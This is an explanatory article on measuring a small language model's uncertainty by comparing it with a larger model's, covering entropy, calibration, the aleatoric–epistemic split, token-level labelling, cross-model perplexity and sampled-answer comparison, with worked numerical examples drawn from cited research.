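# Using a larger language model to check a smaller one's uncertainty

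## Why can't a model's own uncertainty show what it is missing?

One way to find out why a small language model is unsure is to check its uncertainty against a larger model's. A language model is a program that continues text, and it assigns a probability to every continuation it could produce. If those probabilities are spread over many options, the model may lack some knowledge, or the text may allow many continuations. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, proposed running the same text through a much bigger model to see whether it is unsure too. The bigger model is needed because the small model's own probabilities don't show which explanation is right. Part of the reason is a theorem, which takes a few definitions to explain.

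### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A sampling rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. A model with the relevant knowledge puts most of its probability on "Sweden" after "Vänern is the largest lake in", an example from Ahdritz and colleagues. Many different tokens could reasonably follow just "Vänern is".

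Entropy condenses this spread into one number:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over all the options y, and the unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option, 1 bit if it splits its probability equally between two options, and 3 bits if it splits it equally among eight. An entropy near zero means the model is confident, but it may still be wrong.

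Whole answers can be different strings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Researchers therefore often sample many answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, draw 30 samples per question and use an auxiliary model to test which answers imply each other. From here on, p stands for a distribution over answers grouped by meaning.

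A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that this holds even for base models with a billion parameters or fewer when they answer directly. The later training that turns a base model into a chat assistant tends to worsen its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which reward guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

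Good calibration would not solve the whole problem, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not constrain any single one. As Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench*, a model that reports the base rate for every case is calibrated. For example, a model could give the overall default rate as its answer for each of a thousand loan files and be calibrated without using any information in the files.

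*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to illustrate what a model's own uncertainty leaves out. In an extreme version of the example, a model gives heads a probability of 50% for a coin that it has good evidence is fair. It gives the same probability for a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when it has no evidence as to which. Over many such coins, heads comes up half the time in both groups, so both forecasts are calibrated. However, one look at the trick coin would show how it will land, while there is nothing more to learn about the fair coin's next flip.

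AUROC is the usual measure of how well an uncertainty score works. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen case with the property of interest, such as a wrong answer, above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so a very poorly calibrated score can still have an excellent AUROC.

### Three reasons a model can be unsure

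Suppose someone asks a model which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. The answer is insulin, so a model that splits its probability between insulin and cortisol is missing a fact. More training or looking up the answer would help.

The request "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert," from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), is different because it has dozens of right answers. Even a model with complete zoological knowledge would spread its probability over camels, scorpions and the rest, and that spread doesn't need fixing.

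*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses "When did the series The Office end?" as an example of an underspecified question. The American and British series ended in different years. A model could have memorised both dates and still be unable to tell which one the user wants, so the sensible response is to ask.

The right response differs in each case, and a single uncertainty score doesn't show which case applies. Goloburda and colleagues measured how much this weakens uncertainty scores. They took questions with several right answers and rewrote each one in three ways: with a detail added so that only one answer fits, as a request for any one of the answers, and underspecified, with key context removed so that nobody could answer without asking for clarification. They then tested 16 uncertainty scores across five models on 539 questions of each type. They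 rated each score by how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the most uncertain ones are discarded, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning rated 0.589 on single-answer questions, but 0.429 on questions with several right answers and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and underspecified questions. The rating for confidence that the models stated in words fell further, from 0.611 on single-answer questions to 0.262 on questions with several right answers.

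The two drops have opposite causes. When a question has N equally good answers, a model that has learned all of them gives each a probability of 1/N, so each carries a surprise of log₂ N bits. With eight good answers, that is 3 bits of apparent doubt, even though the model is missing nothing. Underspecified questions, which have no answer as written, lower the score instead. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one reading and answered it consistently, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong.

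A model's uncertainty scores may not even tell a user whether a question is clear or ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, a collection of questions, many of which have more than one reading. Six standard uncertainty scores separated the clear questions from the ambiguous ones with AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55, too close to chance (0.5) to be useful.

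### Splitting the total

To say exactly what the scores fail to separate, we need the true answer distribution, p*, as a reference point. This is how a model with nothing left to learn would spread its probability over the answers. For the insulin question, p* puts all the probability on one answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" Tomov and colleagues estimate p* by counting the Wikipedia passages that support each answer. They find 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33.

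Their decomposition then reads:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, −Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y), which Tomov and colleagues call the total uncertainty. It is the average surprise of a model with probabilities p when the answers occur with frequencies p*. The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, p*. This is the aleatoric uncertainty, which even a perfect model would have because more than one answer is valid. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p* to p, Σ p*(y) log₂ (p*(y)/p(y)). This is the epistemic uncertainty, the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities. Better knowledge would remove it, and it is zero only if p equals p*.

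Now take a model that puts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three answers. The entropy of its prediction is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits.

How much of that comes from missing knowledge depends entirely on p*:

| True distribution p* | Aleatoric, H(p*) | Epistemic, KL(p*‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the first answer is right | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| first and second equally right | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
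| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 |
| only the third answer is right | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The total in the first row is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, which is the surprisal of the one right answer, and the model is missing that full bit. In the third row the model matches the truth exactly and is missing nothing, yet its total is higher. The model gives the same three probabilities in all four rows, so its own uncertainty is 1.49 bits in each.

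### The general result

Proposition 3.3 in the paper by Tomov and colleagues extends the example to every prediction. Take any distribution p over K answers, with K at least 2, and any function f that turns p into a score. Then there are two possible true distributions, p*₁ and p*₂, for which

KL(p*₁‖p) = 0 and KL(p*₂‖p) ≥ log K.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, p*₁ is p itself. In the second, the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. Since the K probabilities add up to 1, the lowest is at most 1/K, so the surprise of that answer is at least log K. (In the last row of the example's table, it is 2.32 bits, above the bound of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.) The score f(p) is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model with no gap from a model with a large one.

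"Any function" of p includes entropy, the highest probability, and the gap between the top two probabilities. It also includes self-consistency, the degree to which repeated samples from one model agree in meaning, because sampling more often only gives a better estimate of p. The proof does not extend to a model's internal activations, which may hold information that p lacks, so whether they can show what the model is missing is an empirical question.

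It is also a worst-case result, showing that a troublesome p* exists but not how often one occurs. The score is more useful when every question in a quiz is known to have exactly one right answer. It still doesn't determine the size of the gap, since the same prediction is 1 bit short in the first row of the table and 2.32 bits short in the last. But Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy and epistemic uncertainty are then loosely related, and that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. In the example, a prediction with 1.49 bits of entropy over three answers cannot put more than about 0.51 on any of them, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.96 bits whichever answer is right. Low entropy implies low epistemic uncertainty only with high probability, and only for a model whose average loss is low, because even such a model can sometimes be confidently wrong. This largely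 explains why entropy-based scores do so well in papers that test on trivia questions. In Tomov and colleagues' experiments, the same scores fall to near chance on questions with several valid answers.

If we knew instead that all the answers to a question were equally right, entropy would be useful again, but low entropy would now be the sign that the model was missing some of them. Ambiguity therefore makes the scores unreliable only because nobody knows in advance how much of it a given question has, and p doesn't contain that information.

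### Is the split itself sound?

Uncertainty is usually divided into two categories, though not everyone accepts them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), which gives the standard account, calls the reducible part of uncertainty epistemic and the irreducible part aleatoric. Its example is a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best estimate from too little data.

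In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) collect the formulas researchers have used for this distinction, some of which contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as the disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of them. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates carried nearly the same information.

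Underspecified questions are especially hard to classify. Nahum and colleagues count them as aleatoric, while Tomov and colleagues leave them out because a clarification would resolve them. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty becomes reducible once a chatbot can ask a question back. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, find the aleatoric-epistemic distinction too crude and propose four sources, located in the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the sampling procedure.

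*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough criticism of this distinction. It argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least half a dozen distinct quantities, and that a measure of uncertainty should start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Much of the criticism concerns methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty from inside one model, which Proposition 3.3 gives reason to distrust.

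The decomposition above avoids the worst of this problem because both terms have definite values once p* is fixed. From here on, epistemic uncertainty means KL(p*‖p) and aleatoric uncertainty means H(p*). Underspecified questions remain a separate case, because reducing their uncertainty requires clarification from the user.

A drawback of this definition is that epistemic uncertainty differs from the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers the Frozen question with "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1%. Both answers are correct, but the model's distribution is about 1.3 bits away from the Wikipedia one. Tomov and colleagues report that chat-tuned models do collapse onto a single answer for most questions, including those with several good answers.

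### Where outside information can come from

Bickford Smith and colleagues reject the vocabulary that Tomov and colleagues use but reach much the same conclusion, that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether one can trust the model. Some external grounding is also needed, and where to get it is an open question.

Having more than one observed true answer per question would be enough to show what a model is missing. Johnson and colleagues train on pairs of answers to the same input, and the coins show why this helps. If each coin is flipped twice, the two flips of a fair coin agree half the time, while those of a trick coin always agree, so pairs of flips distinguish the two cases and single flips do not. Most text has no such pairs, however, because only one continuation of each sentence is recorded.

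Dai and colleagues build simulated worlds, such as a made-up credit market, in which they can calculate the true probabilities exactly. These probabilities are ideal for grading a model, but they are only available for questions about the simulation. Counting passages in Wikipedia works for short factual questions, if the count of mentions is a fair estimate of p*.

Adding more models does not by itself solve the problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their disagreement is as large as it can be. But if the three answers are equally right, the average of the predictions equals p* and has zero epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues give this example as a warning about ensembles, which are groups of models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty score. For a second model to help, its distribution has to be closer to p* than the first model's is.

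Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model because of scaling laws, the observation that bigger models trained with more computing power predict text better. They treat the large model's next-token distribution as a stand-in for the true one. This requires no labels or repeated observations, and the distribution is available at every token of any text. Its accuracy depends on what the large model has itself failed to learn.

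## How is a small model's uncertainty checked against a large model?

Ahdritz and colleagues, who introduced the method, give both models the same text and compare them one token at a time. Wherever the small model's entropy is high, they label the token based on the large model's entropy. If the large model's entropy is near zero, the small model probably lacked some knowledge. If it is also high, the text may allow many continuations.

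Researchers have also had a second model score the small model's finished answer, or sampled answers from both models and compared the answers' meanings. Both methods need less access to the small model, but they mainly predict whether an answer is wrong and do little to explain why the small model was unsure.

### Labelling tokens by the large model's entropy

The two models in each pair come from the same family, so they share a vocabulary and training data. One pair is LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, Meta models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model reads an existing text and predicts the next token at every position from the actual words so far. A single forward pass, or run through the network, gives the predictions for all positions, so labelling a text takes one pass of each model. Both models have read the same words at each position,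 so their entropies there are directly comparable.

The small model can also write the text itself. In one demonstration, Ahdritz and colleagues had LLaMA 7B continue a Wikipedia passage and then had LLaMA 30B read the result. This is closer to practical use, where someone might use the method to highlight doubtful words in an answer.

The experiments use text that neither model saw in training. If the large model has memorised a passage, it can predict every word with near certainty, including words that could easily have been different. The method then wrongly counts the small model's uncertainty about those words as a gap in its knowledge.

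Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about Robert Oppenheimer. It quotes one of his examiners, who was relieved that the exam was over because Oppenheimer "was on the point of questioning me". Many verbs could follow "on the point of", and the small model's top three guesses were "saying", "asking" and "being". The large model's entropy for the next word was more than 2 bits lower, and the researchers say the large model seems to be familiar with the quotation.

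To avoid such cases, they use Wikipedia articles created between the end of the LLaMA models' training data and June 2023. They ignore the date of the last edit, since a recently edited article may be mostly old text. This gives them 71,586 articles with about 18.5 million tokens. The text should also be new to the small model, because a small model that had memorised it would be confident at tokens where it would otherwise be unsure, and those tokens would be left out of the comparison.

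Next, Ahdritz and colleagues select the tokens at which the small model is unsure. By default, these are the tokens where its entropy is at least 2 bits, equivalent to an even split among four options, and less than 3 bits, an even split among eight. They set the upper limit because the two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together. Both are often unsure what comes after a full stop, for example. Without the limit, the large model would also be unsure at most of the tokens where the small model's entropy is highest, and anyone could guess many of the labels from the small model's entropy alone.

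Within a band only 1 bit wide, the small model's entropy is a poor shortcut for separating the two labels. Its AUROC is 0.54 for LLaMA 7B and 65B. The researchers handle other bands, such as 1 to 2 bits and 3 to 4 bits, separately.

Ahdritz and colleagues then label tokens by the large model's entropy. A token counts as "epistemic-like" if that entropy is below 0.2 bits. When there are only two candidates, this means the large model puts about 97% or more of its probability on one of them. A token counts as "aleatoric-like" if the large model's entropy is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They discard everything in between, which leaves two clearly separated groups. They add "-like" because high entropy in the large model can also mean that both models lack the same knowledge.

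### Two tokens worked through

Suppose the text so far is "Vänern is the largest lake in" and the small model gives each of four countries a probability of 0.25. Its entropy is 2 bits, so the token is in the band. The large model gives Sweden 0.98 and two other countries 0.01 each, which makes its entropy

0.98 × 0.029 + 2 × 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.16 bits.

This is below 0.2, so the token is epistemic-like.

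Now suppose the text so far is "Sweden has beautiful" and the small model gives 0.25 each to "lakes", "landscapes", "cities" and "people". Its entropy is 2 bits again. This time the large model gives the same four words 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, for an entropy of

2 × 0.3 × 1.74 + 2 × 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.97 bits.

This is within 0.1 bits of the small model's entropy, so the token is aleatoric-like. (The paper's main text describes this group more loosely, as the tokens where the large model's entropy falls in the same band. At 1.97 bits, the example would just miss the band from 2 to 3, but it meets the exact rule in the appendix.)

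The labels fit the decomposition into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty if the large model's distribution is used as p*. The small model gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25, so its surprisal is 2 bits whichever one comes next, and the total uncertainty is 2 bits in both examples. For the lake, 0.16 bits are aleatoric and 1.84 bits are epistemic. For "Sweden has beautiful", 1.97 bits are aleatoric and 0.03 bits are epistemic.

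### Using a single boundary

Discarding the middle cases is fine in an experiment, but a practical tool has to handle every token. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore also test a version with a single boundary at 1 bit. Here is how the two versions treat four possible predictions by the large model, when the small model's entropy is 2 bits:

| Large model's probabilities | Entropy in bits | Label with the middle left out | Label with a 1-bit boundary |
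|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | epistemic-like | epistemic-like |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.97 | none | epistemic-like |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 | none | aleatoric-like |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.97 | aleatoric-like | aleatoric-like |

The second row shows a drawback of this simpler rule. The token counts as epistemic-like even though the large model is hardly confident, with a 60–40 split between two tokens.

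The researchers also tried boundaries of 0.5 and 0.2 bits. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the small model's internal activations, predicted the labels about equally well at each boundary. That doesn't show that the labels themselves are equally good at every boundary. The researchers also note that what counts as "near zero" varies between kinds of text, so a boundary that suits Wikipedia may not suit computer code.

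### What the labels leave out

The label depends on how widely the large model spreads its probability, not on which tokens it favours. Suppose the small model splits its probability evenly among four words and the large model does the same among four other words. Both entropies are 2 bits, so the token is labelled aleatoric-like, even though the models predict none of the same words.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ahdritz and colleagues also tried, would reveal the disagreement between the two models. It is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, each measured from one model's distribution to the mean of both. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if no option has a positive probability under both models. The researchers kept the large model's entropy as their default because it is simpler and their probes already predicted it accurately.

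Finally, the researchers balance the two groups. For most tokens in the band, the large model's entropy is about as high as the small model's, and near-zero values are rare. Suppose 900 aleatoric-like tokens and 100 epistemic-like tokens come after the word "of". The researchers would keep all 100 epistemic-like tokens and a random sample of about 100 aleatoric-like ones. They do the same for every other preceding token so that a probe can't score well just by learning which words tend to come before an uncertain token.

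As a result, half of the tokens in the final set are epistemic-like by design, so the set does not show how common missing knowledge is in ordinary text. Someone who only wants to check a particular passage can skip the balancing.

### Scoring the small model's finished answer

The labelling procedure also skips every token at which the small model is confident, even if that token is wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) proposes a check that covers these errors. The small model first answers a question, always choosing its most probable token. A checking model then reads the question and the answer in a single forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token of the answer.

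In one example, Llama-3-8B is asked what year the US entered the Second World War and confidently answers 1942, when the right answer is 1941. The checking model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely error.

Gorbett and Jana calculate two scores from this one pass. Let x be the question, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the answer, and q the checking model's probabilities. Cross-model perplexity measures how surprised the checking model is by the exact tokens of the answer:

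CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the checking model assigns every token a probability of 1. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the perplexity is 1/√(0.9 × 0.01), or about 10.5. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is about 1.2.

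Cross-model entropy measures how uncertain the checking model is at each position of the answer, on average:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log₂ q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the checking model's vocabulary. Ahdritz and colleagues use the same quantity for their labels, but they apply it to selected tokens instead of averaging it over a whole answer.

Perplexity and cross-model entropy can differ widely. For the answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the perplexity is 10.5 however the checking model distributes the remaining probability, but the entropy depends on that distribution. If the model puts all the remaining probability at each position on a single other token, it is confident at the second position that the answer should be something else, and the cross-model entropy is only 0.27 bits. If it instead spreads its probability at the second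 position evenly over 100 tokens, with 0.01 on each, it doesn't strongly favor any token there, and the cross-model entropy is 3.56 bits.

Perplexity can also be high because of the wording. If the checking model would answer "Paris" and the small model writes "The capital is Paris", the checking model may give "The" a low probability even though the answers are the same. Gorbett and Jana list this as a limitation and report that cross-model entropy is less sensitive to it.

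Long answers raise the opposite problem, because averaging can hide a single wrong word. If all 20 tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering one token's probability to 0.01 raises the perplexity only to 1.39, compared with 10.5 for the two-token answer. Most answers in Gorbett and Jana's tests were very short, with at most 5 tokens for multiple-choice questions and 8 for trivia, but answers to maths problems could run to 256.

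Neither score uses the small model's probabilities, so neither can explain that model's uncertainty. Suppose someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and the small model answers "scorpion" when the checking model gives "camel" most of the probability. The perplexity is high, but the answer is right and the small model may not lack any relevant knowledge. Gorbett and Jana therefore judge the scores by how well they predict errors. On most of their benchmarks, at least one of the two scores predicted errors better than the small model's own entropy did.

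The main attraction of this check is that it takes little compute. It needs one forward pass of the checking model, with no extra training and no correct answers to compare against. Having the checking model write its own answer would take an estimated 1 to T times as much compute, because it has to produce the tokens one after another.

Speculative decoding also saves time by having a large model read several tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time. A small model drafts the tokens, and the large model accepts each with probability min(1, p_large/p_small). Cross-model perplexity instead gives one score for the whole answer.

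The check needs only the text of the small model's answer, so it can also work when that model's probabilities are unavailable. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a similar method for closed models. It runs a closed model's answer through an open proxy model and estimates the uncertainty from the proxy's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

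### Comparing sampled answers

If neither model's probabilities are available, a checker can still compare the models' written answers. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind because commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard did not provide token probabilities. In one example, ChatGPT repeatedly answered that 3691, a prime number, was not prime, and gave false factors such as 7 and 13. Its answers agreed with one another, so a self-consistency check missed the error, but comparing them with a second model's correct answer exposed it.

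SAC3's basic cross-model score is the share of the checking model's answers that differ in meaning from the original answer:

Z = (1/n) Σᵢ C(original, answer i)

Here n is the number of answers from the checking model. C is 0 if two answers mean the same and 1 if they don't, as judged by a language model. That model receives each answer together with its question, because "no" to one wording of a question can mean the same as "yes" to another. The full method also asks both models rephrased versions of the question and adds up the disagreements.

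Zhang and colleagues tested SAC3 on answers from GPT-3.5, with two smaller open models as checkers. The better checker was Guanaco-33B, which has 33 billion parameters. In one test, they paired questions about prime numbers with the wrong answer. The full method caught 99.4% of these errors, while a self-consistency check caught 48.2%. This is weaker evidence than it seems because every number in the test was prime, so a checking model that always answered "yes" would have caught every error.

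Their tests on more varied questions show that a second model doesn't always help. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the comparison with Guanaco-33B detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88. Rephrasing the question for GPT-3.5 alone gave 0.81, and the self-consistency check gave 0.74. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the comparison with Guanaco-33B gave 0.73, below the 0.77 for rephrasing alone. The researchers report that the checking model outperformed GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, but GPT-3.5 was competitive on Natural Questions. On a set of questions about US senators, both checking models often declined to answer, and Guanaco-33B caught only 45.6% of the errors without GPT-3.5's help.

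Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no judgement. They sample several answers from each model, and an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, with 1 for answers that point in the same direction. Three scores follow:

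internal uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the checking models

cross-model part = total uncertainty − internal uncertainty

Suppose the small model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.30 to the checking model's answers. The internal uncertainty is 0.05 and the total is 0.70, so the cross-model part is 0.65. The small model's answers are consistent but differ from the checking model's. This could happen because the small model always gives the same wrong answer, or because it is right and the checking model is wrong.

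Hamidieh and colleagues call the internal part "aleatoric" and the cross-model part "epistemic", but these labels do not match those of Ahdritz and colleagues. Suppose the small model answers the question about type 1 diabetes with "insulin" half the time and "cortisol" half the time, while the large model always answers "insulin". Suppose also, for simplicity, that identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0. The small model's average similarity is then 0.5 both to itself and to the large model, so the internal part is 0.5 and the cross-model part is 0. The small model is missing a fact, but all of its uncertainty is labelled "aleatoric". Comparing the models' entropies, which are 1 bit for the small model and 0 for the large one, would point to missing knowledge.

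This matters less for predicting errors, because the total is still 0.5. Hamidieh and colleagues use the total mainly to predict errors, and on average it predicted them better than the internal uncertainty alone.

Their main experiments also differ from the large-model approach by using five models of similar size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from different developers. They draw two answers from each model, for a total of ten, the same number as a self-consistency check that draws ten answers from one model. The formulas work equally well with a single, larger checking model.

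Very small samples distort the split between the two parts. The average used to calculate internal uncertainty includes each answer's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With only two answers, these self-comparisons make up half of the four pairs, so even two unrelated answers with a similarity of 0 give an internal uncertainty of only 0.5.

### What each comparison needs

Comparing entropies token by token is easiest when both models split text the same way. Otherwise, one model may treat a name as one token while the other splits it into three, so their token positions don't match. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a shared vocabulary is convenient but not essential. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives algorithms for converting one model's token probabilities to another model's vocabulary. They apply to vocabularies built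 by byte-pair encoding, a common method that merges frequent character sequences into tokens.

The other two comparisons avoid this problem because they pass ordinary text between the models. A checking model can split a finished answer into its own tokens. Gorbett and Jana pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen.

The methods also differ in how much access to a model they require. Calculating entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, while perplexity requires only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Sampling answers requires no probabilities but many more model runs. With n samples of each kind, a self-consistency check uses n answers from one model, while the full version of SAC3 uses n answers from the model under test and 2n from the checking model, plus further calls to rephrase the question and compare the answers.

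The choice of method also depends on what the user wants to learn. Only the token-by-token comparison combines both models' uncertainty to classify the source of the small model's uncertainty. The other two methods mainly identify answers that are likely to be wrong.

| Comparison | From the small model | From the checking model | Shared vocabulary | Model runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
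| Entropy at each token | all token probabilities | all token probabilities | helpful; conversion is possible | one forward pass of each model | Is the small model unsure because it lacks knowledge the large model has? |
| Cross-model perplexity | text of one answer | probabilities of the answer's tokens | not needed | one forward pass of the checking model | Is this answer likely to be wrong, given how unexpected its tokens are? |
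| Cross-model entropy | text of one answer | all token probabilities | not needed | the same single pass | Is this answer likely to be wrong, given how unsure the checking model is? |
| Similarity of sampled answers | text of several answers | text of several answers | not needed | several full answers from each model, plus a way to compare meanings | Is the answer likely to be wrong, given how far the models' answers differ? |

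## What does it mean when the small model is uncertain and the large one is confident?

This pattern suggests that the small model lacks knowledge that the large model has. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a passage about Robert Oppenheimer that names his doctoral supervisor, Max Born. LLaMA 7B's top three guesses for the first name were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while LLaMA 30B's entropy was more than 2 bits lower. In the passages they inspected, the tokens where only the small model was unsure tended to be dates, people and technical terms. They call this a qualitative impression, not a count.

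Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The large model's distribution is close to the true one.
2. At this token, the large model puts nearly all its probability on one option.
3. So the true distribution also puts nearly all its probability on one option.
4. The small model spreads its probability over several options.
5. So the small model's spread reflects missing knowledge.

We can measure what each model predicts at this token, but we can't be as sure that the large model's distribution is close to the true one here. Scaling laws only show that larger models predict text better on average.

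### Why high confidence is informative

Calibration gives a better reason to trust the large model here. A calibrated forecast of 50% can come from a fair coin or from ignorance about a trick coin, but a calibrated forecast of 98% leaves much less room for doubt. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 98% at each of 1,000 places. The top token then appears at about 980 of them, so its true probability averages about 98%, which is 2 percentage points short of certainty. The true probability can be below 80% at no more than 100 places, because 100 shortfalls of 20 points would account for that entire average. At the other 900 or more places, one token dominates, with a true probability of at least 80%.

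However, the method applies only where the small model is unsure, and the large model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated there. If the small model is unsure at 50 of the 1,000 places, all 20 of the large model's misses could be among them, and the large model would be wrong 40% of the time where the method relies on it. That is the worst case, but the misses are likely to cluster there somewhat because hard tokens tend to be hard for both models.

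Even when the large model is right, the small model's entropy can overstate how much it is missing. Suppose the small model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over 84 tokens. Its entropy is 2 bits, but the surprise of the right token is only −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. If it instead split its probability evenly among four tokens, including the right one, the entropy and the surprise would both be 2 bits. Anyone running both models can calculate this surprise from the probability that the small model gives to the large model's top token.

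### The large model may have memorised the passage

The calibration argument does not rule out memorisation, because a model that has memorised a passage is confident and right about the next word, even where other words would have fit equally well.

The Oppenheimer passage may contain such a case. It mentions "the mathematical treatment of molecules", and LLaMA 7B's top guesses in place of "mathematical" were "calculation", "study" and "quantum". The larger model's entropy was again more than 2 bits lower, although physics doesn't make "mathematical" the only suitable word. The LLaMA models' training data includes older Wikipedia text, so memorisation is a plausible explanation.

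How much this matters depends on the text. A small model that can't complete the quotation from Oppenheimer's examiner lacks a fact, so the label is correct if the user wants the exact quotation. But a small model that would have written "quantum treatment" instead of "mathematical treatment" isn't missing anything useful.

Making the large model bigger may not solve the problem. A bigger model should have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but Ahdritz and colleagues point out that it may also have memorised more text. It may pick up on regularities that human readers miss, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms. In those cases its confidence reflects real knowledge, even if the token looks like a free choice to a reader.

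Memorisation should be less of a problem when the small model has just written the text. A new answer is unlikely to appear word for word in the large model's training data, though it may contain a famous quotation or stock phrase that does.

### Post-training may have narrowed its answers

Ahdritz and colleagues got their main results from base models. Most people who want a large model to check a small one will use a chat assistant, which is further trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This post-training can lower a model's entropy without teaching it anything.

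Suppose a question has four equally good answers and the small model gives each a probability of 0.25. Its distribution matches the true one exactly and has an entropy of 2 bits. A post-trained large model gives one answer 0.985 and the other three 0.005 each, for an entropy of about 0.14 bits. Under the labelling rule, the small model's uncertainty counts as a lack of knowledge, even though its epistemic uncertainty is zero and the large model's distribution diverges from the true one by 3.7 bits.

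Experiments show that post-training can have this kind of effect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that tuning lowers entropy but raises log loss, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to real text. If the added confidence had come from better predictions, log loss would have fallen too. Both changes were greater in larger models, which is a problem for a method that uses the large model as its reference, but this pattern did not hold in every model family.

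*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation for why post-trained models can be miscalibrated. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence would reduce its training loss, so ordinary training tends to correct the mismatch. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't have this built-in correction. The paper reports more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and many of the post-trained ones were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

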